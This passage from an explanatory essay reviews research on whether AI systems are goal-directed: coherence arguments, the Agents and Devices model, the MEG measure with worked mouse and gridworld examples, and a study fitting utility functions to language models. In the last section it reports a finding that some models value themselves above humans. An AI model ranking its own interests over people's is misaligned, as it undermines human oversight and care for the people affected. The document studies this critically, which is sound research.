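Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but she argues that knowing an agent maximises expected utility can still tell us something about its behaviour. One of her reasons is that Shah's argument is about which behaviours are logically possible, while what matters is how probable they are. For example, learning that a die is loaded doesn't rule out any result of the next throw, but it should change the probabilities we assign to the results.

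Her other reason is that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6, which is $1 more than at the start, and can't use the classes. An observer could explain this by saying that the program enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. But if it actually prefers better memberships and having money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. If it does change, it will behave differently, even though an observer could have found a preference that fitted its old behaviour.

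The pressure to change can also come from the people who build the agent, or from competition with agents that waste less. Grace expects an agent under such pressure to end up with preferences close to its original ones but more consistent. For example, an agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. She also expects it to pursue what it wants more effectively, because it no longer works against itself. She offers these as plausible hypotheses.

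She also doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and after hundreds of thousands of years humans still violate the independence axiom in well-known experiments. The coherence arguments may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences, although its makers' preferences could exert a similar pressure.

Internal preferences are also hard to define. Grace tentatively suggests that something counts as one if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This criterion also refers to behaviour, but it seems to avoid Shah's problem because it covers behaviour in many situations, and a creature that twitches regardless of the consequences doesn't meet it.

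The two positions are more compatible than the essays' titles suggest. Shah's argument shows that the axioms alone can't prove that a capable system has goals. This is compatible with the claim that a system which already has conflicting goals will probably come to pursue them more consistently, and Grace agrees that a coherent agent without apparent goals is logically possible. The remaining dispute is over how many AI systems start out with something like preferences, which the theorems can't settle.

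### Agents and devices

Another reply to Shah is to accept his whole argument and ask instead whether treating the system as a maximiser is the *best* way to predict it. A short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching creature perfectly well. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of each movement and looks up their utilities would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, most people best predict a chess program by treating it as a maximiser and asking which move would help it win.

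This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a goal and mostly takes the best action for it. They calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each description, then use Bayes' rule, with a prior of one half, to find the probability that the system is an agent.

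In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based only on what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate.

To see how the formulas work, suppose the triangle moves right through a corridor of ten empty cells. The device description starts by giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. Each move right raises the probability of another in the same situation, first to 2/5, then to 3/6, and so on. The product for all ten moves is 1/286. Suppose also that one balloon lies ahead and the other three behind. Averaged over all error rates, an agent that wants the balloon ahead makes all ten moves correctly with probability 1/11. The four goals are equally likely beforehand, so the agent description gives the behaviour a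 probability of about 1/44. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. If all four balloons lie behind it, the same ten moves give odds of more than 2,000 to 1 that it is a device.

Orseau and colleagues tried several kinds of behaviour:

| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
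| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule predicts that route poorly. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. The agent description fit this movement much better than the device description if it allowed for changes of goal, but worse if it didn't.

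The verdict therefore depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. The four candidate goals did not include avoiding walls, so the calculation could not have attributed that goal to the triangle that turns at every wall. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative. An awkward consequence is that someone who knows nothing about electronics may predict a laptop best by treating it as if it had goals.

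The method makes precise the idea that a goal should be simpler than the behaviour it explains. One example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. It is purely reactive, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

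However, describing a system as an agent saves less length if the observer allows every possible program as a device. A program that contains a goal and a method of planning is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planning method to the description. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that a reward and planner together cannot be much simpler than the policy they produce. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by counting the time a program takes to run as well as its length.

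### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but replace the two categories with a scale. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), and it adapts Ziebart's causal-entropy method for IRL. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

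1. Choose the decision and the outcome that the mouse might care about, here its movement and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function on that outcome, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For every level of success, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, find the most random policy that achieves it. In this case these policies choose each direction with probability proportional to exp(βU), where β can be any number, including a negative or infinite one.
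4. Find the policy among these that best predicts the mouse, and compare it with a guess that both directions are equally likely.

The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50,

while the random guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

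The score measures how strongly the mouse's moves support "it is after the cheese, with this reliability" over "it moves at random". Each move of the 80 per cent mouse multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 1.21 on average, so twenty moves multiply them by about 47. Rescaling or reversing the utility function doesn't change the score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. The measure therefore shows that getting or missing the cheese is no accident, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest marking avoidance with a minus sign if one wants to distinguish it from pursuit.

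If the utility function is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of functions. If these functions may depend on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the indicator reward. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which variables the functions may depend on, so the observer can leave out the actions.

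The two-room house shows the effect of this choice. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either room, and utility depends only on the room, in the same way at every step. "Go to B" then gets the maximum score of about 0.69 per move. "Always switch" gets 0, because the agent heads for B on half of its moves and for A on the other half, as it would if it moved at random. If utility may also depend on the button pressed, both policies get the maximum. A person who paces between the rooms for exercise would score 0 when utility depends only on the room, although she has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right variable.

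They tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along the top edge, where wind sometimes blows the agent upwards. In one experiment, they raised the rate of random moves in a good policy from 10 to 90 per cent, and its score under the best reward a neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and measured the optimal policy each time.

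| Length of the goal region | Score under the true reward | Score under the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score under the true reward mostly falls, though it rises slightly at the end. When many policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to. The score under the best reward the network found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like an agent that wants only those. In the first row, the true reward scores higher than the best one the network found. The search can therefore miss the best reward, and its result is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

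A high score also reflects only the situations that the agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first move and so lead to different places. They suggest that changing the environment may distinguish true goals from spurious ones, as in earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that adapts when the effects of its actions change. In the rewired house, an agent passes this test if it still ends up in B, but fails if it keeps pressing the old buttons, whatever its score in the original house. The test can't be applied to the twitching creature's utility function, because that function can be written down only after the creature has acted.

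### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can ask a language model about its preferences directly. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models, 18 of them open-source, two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely each model was to prefer one outcome over the other.

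They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistency. Each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of one half, for example, the model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time.

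The claim that a utility function fits a model's preferences could have turned out false, unlike the claim that some reward fits a policy. There are 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, and the utility function has only 1,000 numbers to fit them. One sign of failure would be cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a coin toss decided each preference, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate falls steeply as models get larger, to below 1 per cent for the largest, and that larger models have more definite preferences. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and report troubling examples, including models that value themselves above humans. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced its political bias and carried over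 to new scenarios.

These results are good evidence that the answers of large models have a common structure. But a model can rank outcomes consistently without having a goal. If a program always picks the outcome that comes first in the alphabet, its choices never form a cycle and a utility function fits them perfectly, even though they depend only on spelling. A language model could rank outcomes by how favourably people write about them. That ranking would be real and stable, but it might describe what the model has learnt about people's opinions and have little influence on what the model does when given a task.

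A model that must reply "A" or "B" can't say that two outcomes are impossible to compare, so a definite answer doesn't show that its preferences are complete in the vNM sense. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness only as a proxy for completeness. They also count cycles because, as they note, decisive answers could still be arranged at random. Swapping the order of the options can hide the fact that a model is following a rule about letters. If it always answers "A", it picks each outcome exactly half the time, so the fitted utilities make it look indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

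Calculating MEG from a language model's text wouldn't help, because the text is the model's own action and almost any output would look goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues hope instead to apply their measure to utility functions that depend on a network's internal states. One could also give a model tasks in which it can bring about some of the outcomes it has ranked, and check whether the utilities fitted to its answers predict what it does.
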